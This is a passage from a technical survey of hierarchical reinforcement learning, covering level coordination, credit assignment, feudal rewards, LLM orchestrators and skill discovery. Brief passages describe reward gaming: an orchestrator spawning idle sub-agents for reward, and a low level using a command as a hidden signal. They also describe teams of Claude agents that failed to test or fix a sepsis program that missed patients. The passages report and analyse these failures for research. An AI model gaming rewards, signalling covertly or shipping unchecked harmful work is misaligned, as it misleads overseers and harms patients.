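In most hierarchies the low level observes the command before it acts. Suppose it can see which of two doors is unlocked. A low-level policy must then specify an action for each case, which gives four possible policies.

| Low-level policy | Return if left is unlocked | Return if right is unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 5 | 0 |
| Always go right | 0 | 10 |
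| Go to the unlocked door | 5 | 10 |
| Go to the locked door | 0 | 0 |

The worse equilibrium exists even in this case. If the low level always goes left, the high level does best to unlock the left door. The low level then gains nothing by changing what it would do if the right door were unlocked, because the high level never unlocks it. Going to whichever door is unlocked is the only low-level policy that is best for every command. If the low level follows that policy, the high level gets 5 for unlocking the left door and 10 for unlocking the right, so it unlocks the right.

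The same reasoning applies to longer tasks. Suppose both levels observe the full state and take turns, so that every decision by either level is a step in one large MDP whose state includes the current command. If each decision maximizes the common return in every state and after every command, given how both levels act later, the values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation. With a discount factor below 1, that equation has only one solution, so the joint policy is hierarchically optimal.

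This argument requires the low level to respond optimally to every possible command, including commands the high level never gives. The high level must then choose the best command given those responses. Both levels also need enough information, which hierarchies often restrict by design.

Suppose only the high level observes which of two landmarks is the target, and its commands affect the world only through the low level. The high level gains nothing by choosing commands carefully if the low level ignores them, and the low level gains nothing by following commands that are unrelated to the target. When both are true, neither level can improve the result by changing alone, and the agent finds the target half the time, even though a shared code would let it find the target every time.

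Groups of identical workers have a similar problem if they all use one policy. In the XOR game, two workers earn a reward of 1 only if they choose different actions. If both choose the first action with probability p, their actions differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that separately learned policies can reach the best solution but a shared policy cannot. Choosing each action with probability 1/2 is still an equilibrium, consistent with a theorem in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) that every local optimum among symmetric policies in a symmetric common-payoff game is a Nash equilibrium. A manager can solve the problem by giving the workers different commands, since the same policy can then choose a different action for each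 worker.

### How learning misses it

A low level cannot carry out every command well at first. Suppose the way to the right door is harder to learn, and early in training the low level reaches the left door 80 per cent of the time when it is unlocked but the right door only 20 per cent of the time. Unlocking the left door is then worth 4 and unlocking the right door is worth 2. A high level that learns quickly stops unlocking the right door, so the low level gets no more practice at reaching it. The return rises from 4 to 5 as the low level gets better at reaching the left door, and then stays there.

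The high level's estimate for the right door was correct when it was made, but the low level was still learning then. This non-stationarity does lasting harm here because the high level acts on the old estimate and never collects the experience that would correct it. Relabelling, as in HIRO, can update the commands in old records, but it can't supply experience of routes that the agent never took.

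A shared reward also can't show which level made a mistake. When the high level unlocks the right door and the low level fails to reach it, both receive 0, and the Q-value of the high level's choice falls even though the choice was right. A local reward for reaching the unlocked door would distinguish a bad choice of door from a failure to reach it, as would Dayan and Hinton's rule that a manager learns only when its subordinates obey.

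Other remedies keep the shared reward and make the learners more optimistic. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998), Claus and Boutilier examined simple Q-learners with a common reward and proposed optimistic exploration to make the learners more likely to converge to the best equilibrium. Lenient learners ignore many of the low rewards they receive early on. In the door example, a lenient high level would keep unlocking the right door while the low level improves, because that door sometimes yields 10. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* argues that such methods are best understood as ways of selecting an equilibrium. They can also mislead the agent, because a lenient high level would ignore the low rewards and overrate the right door even if it yielded 10 only by luck, one time in five.

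### Two-level Q-learning

Making the high level learn more slowly than the low level can keep it from abandoning a command too early. Manenti and Iannelli (2025) proved in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that the two levels can then converge even though each level's learning problem depends on the other's policy. An earlier proof assumed that the low-level problem did not depend on the high-level policy.

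In their algorithm, Feudal Q-learning, the high level chooses a goal every T steps and learns from the task reward collected over those steps. The low level observes the state, the goal and the number of steps since the goal was set. Its reward is up to the designer. Both levels use ordinary Q-learning updates, and the theorem requires that:

- there are finitely many states, actions and goals, and all rewards are bounded;
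- each level learns from experience collected with its current policy, whose probabilities change smoothly with its Q-values;
- both learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, and the ratio of the high level's rate to the low level's goes to zero;
- both levels try every choice in every state infinitely often, but choose the highest-valued one with a probability that approaches 1;
- the policies behave regularly as the Q-values become very large, which helps to keep the estimates from growing without limit.

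The smoothness condition excludes the common policy of taking the highest-valued action except for occasional random choices, because a tiny change in the values can change which action is highest. A policy that gives higher-valued actions gradually higher probabilities satisfies the condition. The requirement to learn from current policies rules out replaying old experience, which HIRO and HAC depend on.

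The proof relies on the high level learning more slowly than the low level. Because the high level barely changes while the low level learns, the low level converges to its best response. The low level can then be treated as always having finished learning, so the high level faces a nearly stationary problem and converges too.

Manenti and Iannelli show that the limit is both a Nash equilibrium and a Stackelberg equilibrium. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader, here the high level, chooses the policy that is best for itself, given that the follower will respond with the policy that is best for the follower. The limit also satisfies a Bellman equation for every goal in every state, including goals that the final high-level policy never sets. This condition on the low level is therefore stricter than that of an ordinary Nash equilibrium, which would allow the policy of always going left.

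However, each level's best response maximizes its own reward. If the low level is rewarded only for reaching goals quickly, it can converge to taking a shortest path through states that carry penalties. The high level can avoid goals that lead to such paths, but it can't change how the low level reaches them. If the low level instead learned from the same return as the high level and observed the full state, its best policy would ignore the goals, much as Jameson's low level learned to ignore its plans. Every goal would then be worth the same to the high level, which violates the proof's simplifying assumption that one goal has the highest value.

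Manenti and Iannelli also tested the algorithm in a small grid world, with five runs per setting, and it reached the same reward as flat Q-learning. Increasing the high level's learning rate sped up learning at first, but too high a rate kept the agent from reaching the best policy, as the theory predicts. Adding some of the task reward to the low level's goal reward also sped up convergence, although the theorem doesn't establish which mixture is best.

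### Hiding the task reward from many workers

Peter Dayan returned to reward hiding in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019), this time with several workers acting at once. Only the manager received the task reward, and it sent each worker a message that set that worker's local reward. Ahilan and Dayan expected this to make the workers more predictable, because each worker's reward depends on its message and not on what the other workers are learning.

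Their main test resembles the hidden-target example. A speaker sees the colour of the target landmark but can't move or see the listener. The listener can move and sees all the landmarks, but doesn't know which is the target. The task reward is minus the listener's distance from the target. In the feudal version, the speaker is the manager and each of its messages stands for one landmark. The listener's reward is minus its distance from the landmark that the message stands for, whether or not that is the target.

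Ahilan and Dayan trained the workers first, using messages from an untrained manager, so that the workers could practise many different subgoals. They expected that without this pretraining, the manager would underrate subgoals that were hard to learn and stop setting them. They also made the manager repeat each message for eight steps to give the workers time to respond.

The table compares the feudal hierarchy with two methods that gave every agent the task reward. In one, each agent learned separately, and in the other, MADDPG, the critics could use every agent's observations and actions during training. The figures are average rewards per listener after 100,000 episodes, and values closer to zero are better.

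| Listeners | Landmarks | Feudal | Shared reward, MADDPG | Shared reward, separate learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 |
| 1 | 6 | −6.91 | −6.69 | −18.10 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 |
| 3 | 6 | −7.10 | −11.13 | −18.90 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 |

With one listener and few landmarks, MADDPG did slightly better than the feudal hierarchy, so a shared reward can be enough when the critics have more information. As the number of landmarks or listeners grew, the shared-reward methods fell far behind. But the feudal agents had advantages unrelated to reward hiding. Ahilan and Dayan had fixed the meaning of each message in advance, while the other agents had to develop their own code. The feudal agents also had an initial training phase and repeated messages. The experiment shows that these features work well together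 when a designer can supply suitable subgoals, but not how much of the gain comes from reward hiding.

In a second task, three workers had to cover three target landmarks while avoiding three decoys and collisions. The manager's reward counted only the targets, and the workers received the collision penalties themselves. The feudal team covered more than twice as many targets as the MADDPG team, and both shared-reward teams collided over four times as often as the feudal team. Unlike HIRO's worker, these workers could learn to avoid harm that their subgoals did not account for.

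### Passing down the manager's advantage

A designer doesn't have to invent local rewards if the manager's own value estimates can supply them. Marzi, Alippi and Cini (2025), in *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reward each worker with its manager's advantage. If a goal stays in force for n steps, each of those steps earns the worker 1/n of

A = E[ R + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

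where R is the reward the worker collects from the environment during the n steps, and V is the manager's value function. The worker thus earns more when the manager's goal turns out better than the manager expected. In hierarchies with three levels, sub-managers receive a share of the top manager's advantage plus the environment reward of the worker they are directing.

These rewards agree with the task for the same reason as potential-based shaping. If V stays fixed while the worker learns, and t counts the manager's decisions, the sum of the advantages is

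Σ γᵗ [ R_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) ] = Σ γᵗR_t − V(s₀)

The last term is fixed, so maximizing the advantages also maximizes the return. Dividing each advantage evenly over n steps changes the discounting slightly, so the proof assumes discount factors close to 1 and goals that do not last too long. It also assumes that workers are interchangeable, with the same kinds of observations, actions and rewards, and that each level learns while the others stay fixed.

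Marzi and colleagues trained all the levels at once to save data, so their experiments don't meet the last assumption. Even when that assumption holds, the theorem proves only that each level is improving the right quantity given what the others do. Two levels that have settled on the left door satisfy that condition, and neither can increase the shared reward by changing alone.

The advantage-based reward made a large difference in a foraging task with ten agents. Eating food immediately raised an agent's own reward, while delivering it to a fixed place extended the episode and could bring more reward later. Marzi and colleagues compared three rewards for the workers, running each eight times. The table shows average returns.

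| Worker's reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's advantage | 1,467 | 1,221 | 1,168 |
| Manager's advantage plus environment reward | 1,682 | 768 | 381 |
| Environment reward only | 565 | 446 | 375 |

In the hard version, the agents learned to cooperate only when the workers did not receive the environment reward directly. Each agent had its own environment reward rather than one for the whole team, so the result is stronger evidence against rewarding workers for immediate gains than against sharing a team reward. In a second task, where robots explored an area together, all three rewards led to similar scores.

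### Orchestrators and sub-agents

Teams of language-model agents often have the same two levels. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as a hierarchy in which one orchestrator plans the task, creates sub-agents while the task is running, and combines their results. The sub-agents can have different roles and tools, and several can work at once.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys how developers train teams of LLM agents. When every agent receives the same final reward, an agent that contributes almost nothing earns as much credit as the rest. Likewise, a message that points out a flaw in the plan may save a 1,500-step run, yet it gets the same credit as routine messages. Some methods try to estimate how much worse the team would have done without a particular agent or message. Among the 84 works surveyed through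 May 2026, Zhang found only one that did this for individual messages.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, avoids part of the problem by training only the orchestrator. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report by its Kimi Team, describes the sub-agents as fixed copies of the model from earlier in training. The orchestrator treats their answers as observations, and the training objective excludes their own steps. The Kimi Team chose this design because training the sub-agents too would make training unstable and credit ambiguous, since the correctness of the final answer doesn't show which sub-agents did their jobs.

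The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures how well the team solved the task. The first, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents. Without it, training can end in what the Kimi Team calls serial collapse, where the orchestrator does everything itself. This is another case of the high level no longer trying a command. But an orchestrator can earn r_parallel by creating many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards it for subtasks that the sub-agents complete. The weights on these two rewards, λ₁ and λ₂, fall to zero during training, leaving the task outcome as the only reward. Zhang notes that the public description does not give the schedule.

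The Kimi Team also limits the number of critical steps in a run, which at each stage are the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes one step and then starts three sub-agents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage has 31 critical steps. Dividing the same 52 steps evenly among four sub-agents would reduce the total to 14, while adding idle sub-agents would not reduce it at all.

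On searches that cover many sources, the swarm scored 79.0 per cent on a combined measure of accuracy and completeness, compared with 72.8 per cent for a single agent. It was also up to 4.5 times as fast. The report does not compare this with training the sub-agents too. Freezing the sub-agents gives the orchestrator a stationary problem, but limits the team to the best result those sub-agents can deliver.

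### A shared instruction is not a shared training reward

A training reward changes an agent's policy, whereas an instruction is part of the input to an existing policy. For example, while Kimi's orchestrator is being trained, its sub-agents receive instructions from it but no reward for following them. Agents can also share an instruction without having been trained as a team.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this last case with five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had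 to treat at least 27 of them to meet the first goal. That would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if it discharged everyone else. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to decide which one to sacrifice.

Srinivasan and colleagues had a single agent and a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model, each write a program to detect sepsis. The manager gave each programmer one of the program's eight parts. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.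 A more capable model is therefore not reliably safer in a team.

The agents had no conflicting goals, but they divided the work so that none was responsible for the whole result. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished sepsis program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix it when they did. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 percentage points higher than teams. After Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. Another language model identified the behaviours from the transcripts with access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgements. In the recommender task, the same behaviours explained much less of the gap.

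Each programmer's part resembles a MAXQ subtask whose return stops at its own boundary, because the programmer could finish it successfully while leaving the full program in a bad state. Asking the agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to consider safety. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and put one programmer in charge of meeting it, with permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, this raised the score by 32 points over the ordinary team.

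These results show that giving copies of one model a common goal in their instructions isn't enough to make the team act as that model does alone. They leave open how a team would behave after training on a common reward.

### Agreement between levels and agreement with people

Even when the levels reach their joint optimum, they serve people only as well as the reward reflects what people want. If the task reward doesn't account for an obstacle that a household robot should avoid, both levels can coordinate on a route that fails to avoid it. Better coordination would only make the robot take that route faster. In teams of language models, the reward often comes from one model judging another's work. Zhang warns that when both models belong to the same family, their standards can drift together until the judge's reward carries little information.

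One proposal, the assistance game, makes a human one of the players. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* describes the robot's payoff in this game as exactly the human's payoff, although the robot may first have to learn what that is. This removes the conflict of interest by definition, but the human and the robot are still in a common-payoff game and can settle on a poor equilibrium, just as two levels of a hierarchy can.

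A hierarchy may make it easier for people to notice a problem. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that a person can follow and correct a robot's high-level decisions, such as "reach the stairs", far more easily than the forces at its joints. But this helps only if the low level does what the command appears to mean, which a shared reward does not ensure. For example, HiPER has no reward for reaching its subgoals, so it could earn the maximum return while using "find and cool a cup" as a signal for something else. A feudal reward for reaching the stated subgoal would train the low level to do what the command says, but the low level could then sacrifice task reward to reach that subgoal.

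## Where the sub-policies come from

Most of the hierarchies described so far rely on a person's knowledge of the task. Dayan and Hinton divided their maze into squares, Dietterich wrote out the taxi's subtasks, and Nachum and colleagues expressed HIRO's goals as changes in position because its robot had to reach a location. Researchers disagree about how much of this knowledge a person has to supply.

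A designer who understands the task can choose suitable subgoals, but the local rewards are then only as good as the designer's definitions. In the MAXQ version of Parr's maze, for instance, stepping back into the last intersection counted as leaving the hallway. Few designers could define subgoals for every task an agent might face. The option-critic needs no subgoals, but it learns nothing until the agent has found the task reward. Other methods learn sub-policies before any task reward arrives, from how the environment's states connect or from the effects of the agent's own behaviour. More recent ones use models already trained on recorded behaviour or text.

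### Bottleneck states

The lecture slides *Temporal Abstraction in RL* list several early proposals for which states make useful subgoals. These include states that the agent visits often only on successful runs, states where certain variables change value, and states that lie between densely connected regions. The last are called bottlenecks, and the standard example is a doorway. An agent that can reliably reach a doorway can explore the next room even by moving at random.

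To find bottlenecks, an agent can treat its experience as a graph, with a node for each state and a link wherever a single action leads from one state to another. For example, in a map of seven squares, squares 1, 2 and 3 form the left room, square 4 is the doorway, and squares 5, 6 and 7 form the right room. The agent can stay put or move between any two squares in the same room, but the doorway connects only to squares 3 and 5.

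One measure of a bottleneck is betweenness, which counts how often a state lies on the shortest paths between other states:

b(v) = Σ (number of shortest paths from s to t through v) / (number of shortest paths from s to t)

The sum runs over all pairs of other states s and t. Every path between the rooms passes through the doorway, so square 4 scores 3 × 3 = 9. Squares 3 and 5 score 8 each and the rest score 0. Another method, Q-Cut, looks for the weakest set of links whose removal separates a start state from a goal. Cutting one link beside the doorway separates square 1 from square 7, whereas isolating square 1 from its neighbours requires cutting two.

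The agent then creates an option for the bottleneck. The usual local reward is 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise, and the option stops there. Because this reward depends only on the map, the same option remains useful when the goal moves to another part of the right room. But the reward doesn't reflect penalties along the way or what is beyond the door. An option trained on this reward went straight through Sutton and colleagues' field of penalties. And if the goal is in square 2, an agent in square 1 that heads for the doorway is going the wrong way.

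The usual objection to bottleneck methods is that the agent must explore the environment before it can find the bottlenecks. It can't recognize a doorway as the link between two rooms until it has been in both, and by then it has already done the exploring that the option was meant to help with. Some early methods required the agent to solve the task several times before they proposed a subgoal. L-Cut reduces this burden by building a small graph from each episode, but Klissarov and colleagues note that most bottleneck methods still struggle in large or continuous environments, where the agent can't list the states. They add that, with some exceptions, nobody understands well how aiming for bottlenecks helps an agent earn more reward or plan faster.

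### Eigenoptions

Eigenoptions also use the graph of states, but they follow its overall shape instead of stopping at particular nodes. The shape comes from the graph Laplacian, which in its simplest form is the matrix

L = D − W

W has a 1 for every pair of neighbouring states and 0 elsewhere, and D has each state's number of neighbours on its diagonal. An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers e, one for each state, that L only rescales, so Le = λe, where λ is the eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue is 0, and on a connected map its eigenvector has the same number everywhere, which gives the agent no direction. The eigenvector with the second smallest eigenvalue changes as gradually as possible between neighbours while still taking different values at the far ends of the map.

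On the seven squares, λ is about 0.27 and the eigenvector is −1 for squares 1 and 2, −0.73 for square 3, 0 for the doorway, 0.73 for square 5, and 1 for squares 6 and 7. Square 1 has two neighbours, so applying L gives 2 × (−1) − (−1 − 0.73) = −0.27 there, which equals λ × (−1).

An eigenoption learns from the local reward

r(s, s′) = e(s′) − e(s)

A trip from square 1 to square 6 earns the following:

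| Move | 1 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local reward | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

In the original design, the option stops where no action has a positive value, here squares 6 and 7. Unlike the bottleneck option, it continues through the doorway to the far side. Reversing the sign of e gives a second option for the way back. On a larger map, eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues give options that cross smaller parts of the map. A high-level policy that chooses among such options at random spreads through the environment in far fewer decisions than one that chooses single steps. A related method, covering options, builds an option from the second eigenvector alone to shorten the time random choices take to visit every state.

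The agent doesn't have to store the whole matrix. It can instead learn the successor representation, which has equivalent eigenvectors, one step at a time. This representation records how often the agent can expect to visit each state from each other state, with later visits discounted. Neural networks can also approximate the eigenvectors directly, and researchers have used these networks to learn options for Atari games and 3D navigation.

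The local reward has the form of potential-based shaping with γ = 1, but it replaces the task reward instead of adding to it. An eigenoption therefore takes the same route across the map whether that route contains rewards or penalties. The standard objection to eigenoptions is that they ignore the task in this way, and Klissarov and colleagues describe recent attempts to fix this by using representations that include reward as well as distance.

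The mapping problem also partly affects eigenoptions. Most objectives for training the networks assume that the agent can sample states evenly from the whole environment. In practice, the agent alternates between using its current options to reach new states and recomputing the eigenvectors with those states included.

### Skills that an observer can tell apart

A third family of methods looks for a varied set of behaviours. The agent has several skills, each with a label z, and each should lead to states from which an observer could guess the label. *Diversity Is All You Need* (DIAYN), a 2019 method by Benjamin Eysenbach and others, expresses this through mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

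I(s; z) = H(z) − H(z | s)

H(z) is the uncertainty about the skill before observing a state, and H(z | s) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Written as averages, the difference is E[log p(z | s)] − E[log p(z)]. The agent picks skills with known probabilities p(z), usually equal, but doesn't know p(z | s). DIAYN therefore trains a second network, the discriminator, to estimate it. If q(z | s) is the discriminator's estimate, the local reward for skill z in state s is

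r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

Using an estimate can only lower the average, so raising this reward raises a lower bound on the mutual information.

In each round of training, the agent draws a skill at random and follows its policy for a fixed number of steps. The discriminator then learns to predict the skill from the states visited, and the policy learns to earn more of the local reward. DIAYN also rewards each skill for varying its actions, so that skills differ in the states they reach and not just in how they move. With four equally likely skills and natural logarithms, the local reward is log 0.9 − log 0.25 = 1.28 in a state where the discriminator gives the right skill a probability of 0.9. The reward is 0 when that probability is 0.25, the chance level, and −1.61 when it is 0.05.

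Skills can earn the maximum reward without being useful. Suppose an agent on the seven-square map has two skills and starts in the left room. If one skill stays on square 1 and the other on square 2, the discriminator soon identifies both with certainty, and each earns log 2 = 0.69 per step. No pair of skills can earn more, so going through the doorway would not increase the reward. Klissarov and colleagues report that skills learned this way tend to cover only a small area. One remedy replaces mutual information with an objective that favours large movements.

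Distinct skills can also be hard to combine. A skill may scatter the agent over many states that no other skill visits, so the discriminator can identify the skill but a planner can't predict where the agent will end up. The DADS method therefore rewards a skill when knowing it makes the next state easier to predict. In every variant, the discriminator changes while the policy learns, so each skill's reward is non-stationary even before a high-level policy starts to use it.

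None of these three methods can find the right sub-policies for the keypad lock. Renaming the keys leaves the lock's transitions unchanged, so the agent has no basis for preferring any of the 256 four-key runs until it receives the task reward. A discriminator could also tell any four different runs apart equally well. Four of the 256 runs picked at random would include the three that the code needs about once in 690,000 tries, assuming those three differ. The methods work in mazes because doorways tend to be useful for reaching many goals. When the environment's structure doesn't show what is useful, the agent needs other information, such as recordings of people opening similar locks.

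### Google's internal reinforcement learning

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google used recorded behaviour in this way in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025). They first trained a sequence model, a network that predicts the next item from everything before it, on the observations and actions of expert agents. The recordings contained no rewards and no labels for what the experts were trying to do. The researchers wanted to find out whether the model would still develop something like sub-policies, and whether reinforcement learning could use them.

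The tasks closely resemble the keypad. In the grid world, an agent on a seven-by-seven board with four walls has to step on coloured squares in a set order. Stepping on the wrong colour ends the episode, and the only reward is 1 for completing the sequence within 100 steps. The eight colours always occur in four fixed pairs (0-1, 2-3, 4-5 and 6-7). The recordings show experts completing three pairs in a row. The test task is a sequence of six pairs, or 12 colours, and none of its transitions between pairs occur in the recordings.

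In the second environment, a simulated four-legged ant walks on a four-by-four board by applying forces at its eight joints. It learns from recordings of three-colour sequences and then has to visit four colours in a new order within 500 steps.

### Steering the model from inside

Kobayashi and colleagues first checked what the trained model represents. At each step the model passes 256 numbers, its activations, from layer to layer. A simple classifier could partly read the expert's current subgoal from these activations, and its accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to about 50 per cent around the middle of the grid-world model. The model was trained only to predict the next action and observation, but information about where the expert is heading helps with that prediction.

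They then changed the activations in a middle layer. A controller replaces the list of activations e with e + Ue, where U is a learned matrix. With one controller for each subgoal and correct labels for when each should be active, the model, with its weights unchanged, completed a high proportion of the new test sequences. The network therefore already had the low-level skills but lacked a way to use them in a new order.

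Another network, the metacontroller, learns to do this without labels. At each step it proposes a short code z̃ of eight numbers, and a gate β between 0 and 1 decides how much of the proposal to accept:

z_t = β_t z̃_t + (1 − β_t) z_{t−1}

The old code is kept when β is near 0, and the new one replaces it when β is near 1. A decoder turns the code into the matrix U. The gate acts as an option's termination condition, and the code identifies the option.

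The metacontroller learns from recordings while the sequence model stays frozen. Its objective rewards codes that make the recorded actions more predictable and penalizes codes whose distribution departs from a standard bell curve. During this training it receives the whole recording, including later steps, because an expert's first steps often fit several subgoals. A proposed code that the gate doesn't let through can match the bell curve without making the actions harder to predict, so the metacontroller incurs the penalty mainly when it switches. The gate learned to stay almost closed and to open when the expert turned to a new subgoal, even though the objective didn't penalize switching directly.

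Reinforcement learning starts only after this. A new high-level policy chooses a code, and the metacontroller holds it until the gate opens, when the policy chooses again. Kobayashi and colleagues call this internal reinforcement learning because the policy's actions are changes to the model's activations, and the sequence model counts as part of the environment. Only the high-level policy learns at this stage, from the task reward. If each code reliably triggered one of the four colour pairs, choosing codes at random would complete the six-pair task once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts. Sampling single actions from the pretrained model succeeds about once in a million attempts.

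### What the comparisons show

Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate in both environments, and none of the four alternatives learned the tasks within a million episodes. Kobayashi and colleagues trained ten sequence models for each environment and three metacontrollers for each model.

| Method | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Internal reinforcement learning | High success rate |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same pretrained model | Too few successes to learn from |
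| CompILE, an earlier method that finds sub-policies in recordings | Failed |
| New code at every step | Early successes, but no improvement |
| Sequence model and metacontroller trained together | Success stayed near zero |

The ordinary learner had the same network, with the same subgoals represented inside it, but could not use them. It repeated sequences from the recordings but didn't try new combinations. This is evidence against the idea that a flat learner will exploit whatever hierarchy forms inside its network, at least when rewards are this rare. The version with a new code at every step did find the reward early on, so its failure suggests that the problem was credit assignment. Kobayashi and colleagues support this with a calculation for a simplified case, in which the noise in an ordinary policy gradient grows with the number of steps but the noise in the internal policy gradient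 does not.

Training the metacontroller jointly with the sequence model failed because the metacontroller usually switched once at the start and then kept a single code for the whole episode. Similarly, one option in the option-critic can grow to cover an entire task. Freezing the sequence model prevented this failure, because the metacontroller then had to use the subgoals the model already represented.

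The evidence is narrower than the contrast in the table suggests. Kobayashi and colleagues plot the final success rates without giving numbers, and they divide the ant's rate by the expert's 0.7, so a curve at 1 means success in 70 per cent of attempts. Single codes were unreliable. Activating a "go to blue" code partway through an episode raised the ant's chance of reaching blue from 23 to 36 per cent, and a code for a step between colours that never occurred in the recordings raised success from 10 to 24 per cent. These codes came from random samples, so a trained policy can probably find better ones.

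The test tasks also used only pieces that the experts had practised, and the metacontroller worked best with nearly perfect recordings. For every method, Kobayashi and colleagues chose the settings that did best in reinforcement learning on the test task. They caution that the setup was tightly controlled and leave larger models, including language models, to later work.

Here the low level has no reward of its own and learns by imitating experts, so its behaviour can diverge from the task wherever the experts' aims did. If the experts had walked through a field of penalties to reach a colour, the codes would tend to reproduce that route, and the high-level policy could avoid it only by choosing other codes. A skill that no expert showed would probably be missing.

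### Subgoals and rewards from language models

Text is another record of how people divide up tasks. Klissarov and colleagues distinguish several uses of language models in hierarchies, including giving feedback on behaviour, writing rewards as code and acting as the policy. Qian and colleagues' L2HR uses a language model to turn a person's wishes into rewards. In *Skill-Latent Rewards*, Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2026) use a language model to choose both the subgoals and the local rewards.

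SKILL-LR first prompts a language model for several ways of dividing a task into subgoals. It then trains an agent with each division and keeps the one with the highest average return. In DoorKey, a grid world where the agent must fetch a key to get through a locked door, the best division had three subgoals: pick up the key, open the door and reach the goal. A version with separate subgoals for walking to the key and to the door did worse. The order of the subgoals is fixed, so no high-level policy has to learn it. A vision-language model identifies the current subgoal from each image.

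The language model then writes several candidate formulas for judging an action in light of the current subgoal. SKILL-LR checks that they work in the environment, and the language model picks the best. The chosen formula turns each step into a list of numbers, z_t. A recurrent network F reads these lists in order and predicts the episode's return, and the agent's reward is the change in that prediction:

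r_{t+1} = F(z_{t+1}) − F(z_t)

If picking up the key raises the predicted return from 0.3 to 0.7, the agent immediately receives a reward of 0.4. If it then wanders off and the prediction falls to 0.6, it loses 0.1. Over an episode, these changes add up to the last prediction minus the first, so without discounting, the total agrees with the task reward to the extent that the last prediction is accurate. The network can't give credit for something that affects the task reward if its inputs don't include it.

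On DoorKey, with four training runs per method, SKILL-LR came close to the best possible return within a few hundred thousand steps. It learned faster and more consistently than an agent trained only on the task reward, two earlier methods for spreading a final reward over an episode, and a version of SKILL-LR that judged every step against the whole task rather than the current subgoal. The last comparison is the most informative because little else differs between the two versions. The agent trained only on the task reward learned most slowly but in some cases finished about 5 per cent higher.

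In a harder task with two locked doors in sequence, SKILL-LR had the highest and most stable results over three runs. Much of its lead over the other reward methods arose because those methods failed during training. The return predictors of two of them produced invalid numbers in two of the three runs, and the third method failed in every run. The only other agent to complete all three runs used the task reward, and it improved much more slowly. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison also argue mathematically that subgoals reduce the variance of the return, but they assume that the rewards for different subgoals are almost unrelated, even though opening a door depends on having fetched the key.

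The method still needed a designer, even with the language model. To train the vision-language model, Shoaeinaeini and Harrison wrote rules that read the current subgoal from the simulator's internal state, which a robot in a real house would not have. One rule labelled the subgoal as "pick up the key" whenever the agent wasn't carrying the key, even if the agent had already opened the door and dropped it. In that case, the trained model correctly identified the subgoal as reaching the goal. A reward based on the rule itself would have sent the agent back for a key it no longer needed.

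### The cost of discovery

Finding the task structure needed to define sub-policies can take more experience and computation than solving the task with a flat learner. Klissarov and colleagues call this a common pitfall. An agent with one maze to solve gains little from mapping it, computing eigenvectors and training several options if plain Q-learning would have reached the goal by then.

Discovering options can save training steps overall if the agent reuses them across many tasks. Suppose discovery takes 10 million steps, a flat learner needs 2 million steps for each new task, and an agent with the discovered options needs 500,000. The options then save 1.5 million steps per task, so the hierarchy uses fewer steps in total from the seventh task onwards. If the options suit only some of the tasks, it takes more tasks to reach that point, and if they slow learning on the others, the agent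 may never reach it. Options that depend only on the map have an advantage here because they remain valid when the reward changes, though they may fit any single task less well than options trained on its reward.

The other way to justify the training needed to learn sub-policies is to use data that already exist. For the grid world, Kobayashi and colleagues trained each sequence model on 256,000 batches of 1,024 recordings, or about 262 million counting repeats, and each metacontroller on another 33 million. The ordinary learner started from the same sequence model, so the comparison accounts for the sequence model's training but not the metacontroller's. The method would not have been worthwhile if the agent had needed to collect all those recordings itself to solve one 12-colour sequence. It makes sense when the recordings already exist, as text does for language models, or when the same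 frozen model can be used for many later tasks.

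## Whether hierarchy helps beyond exploration

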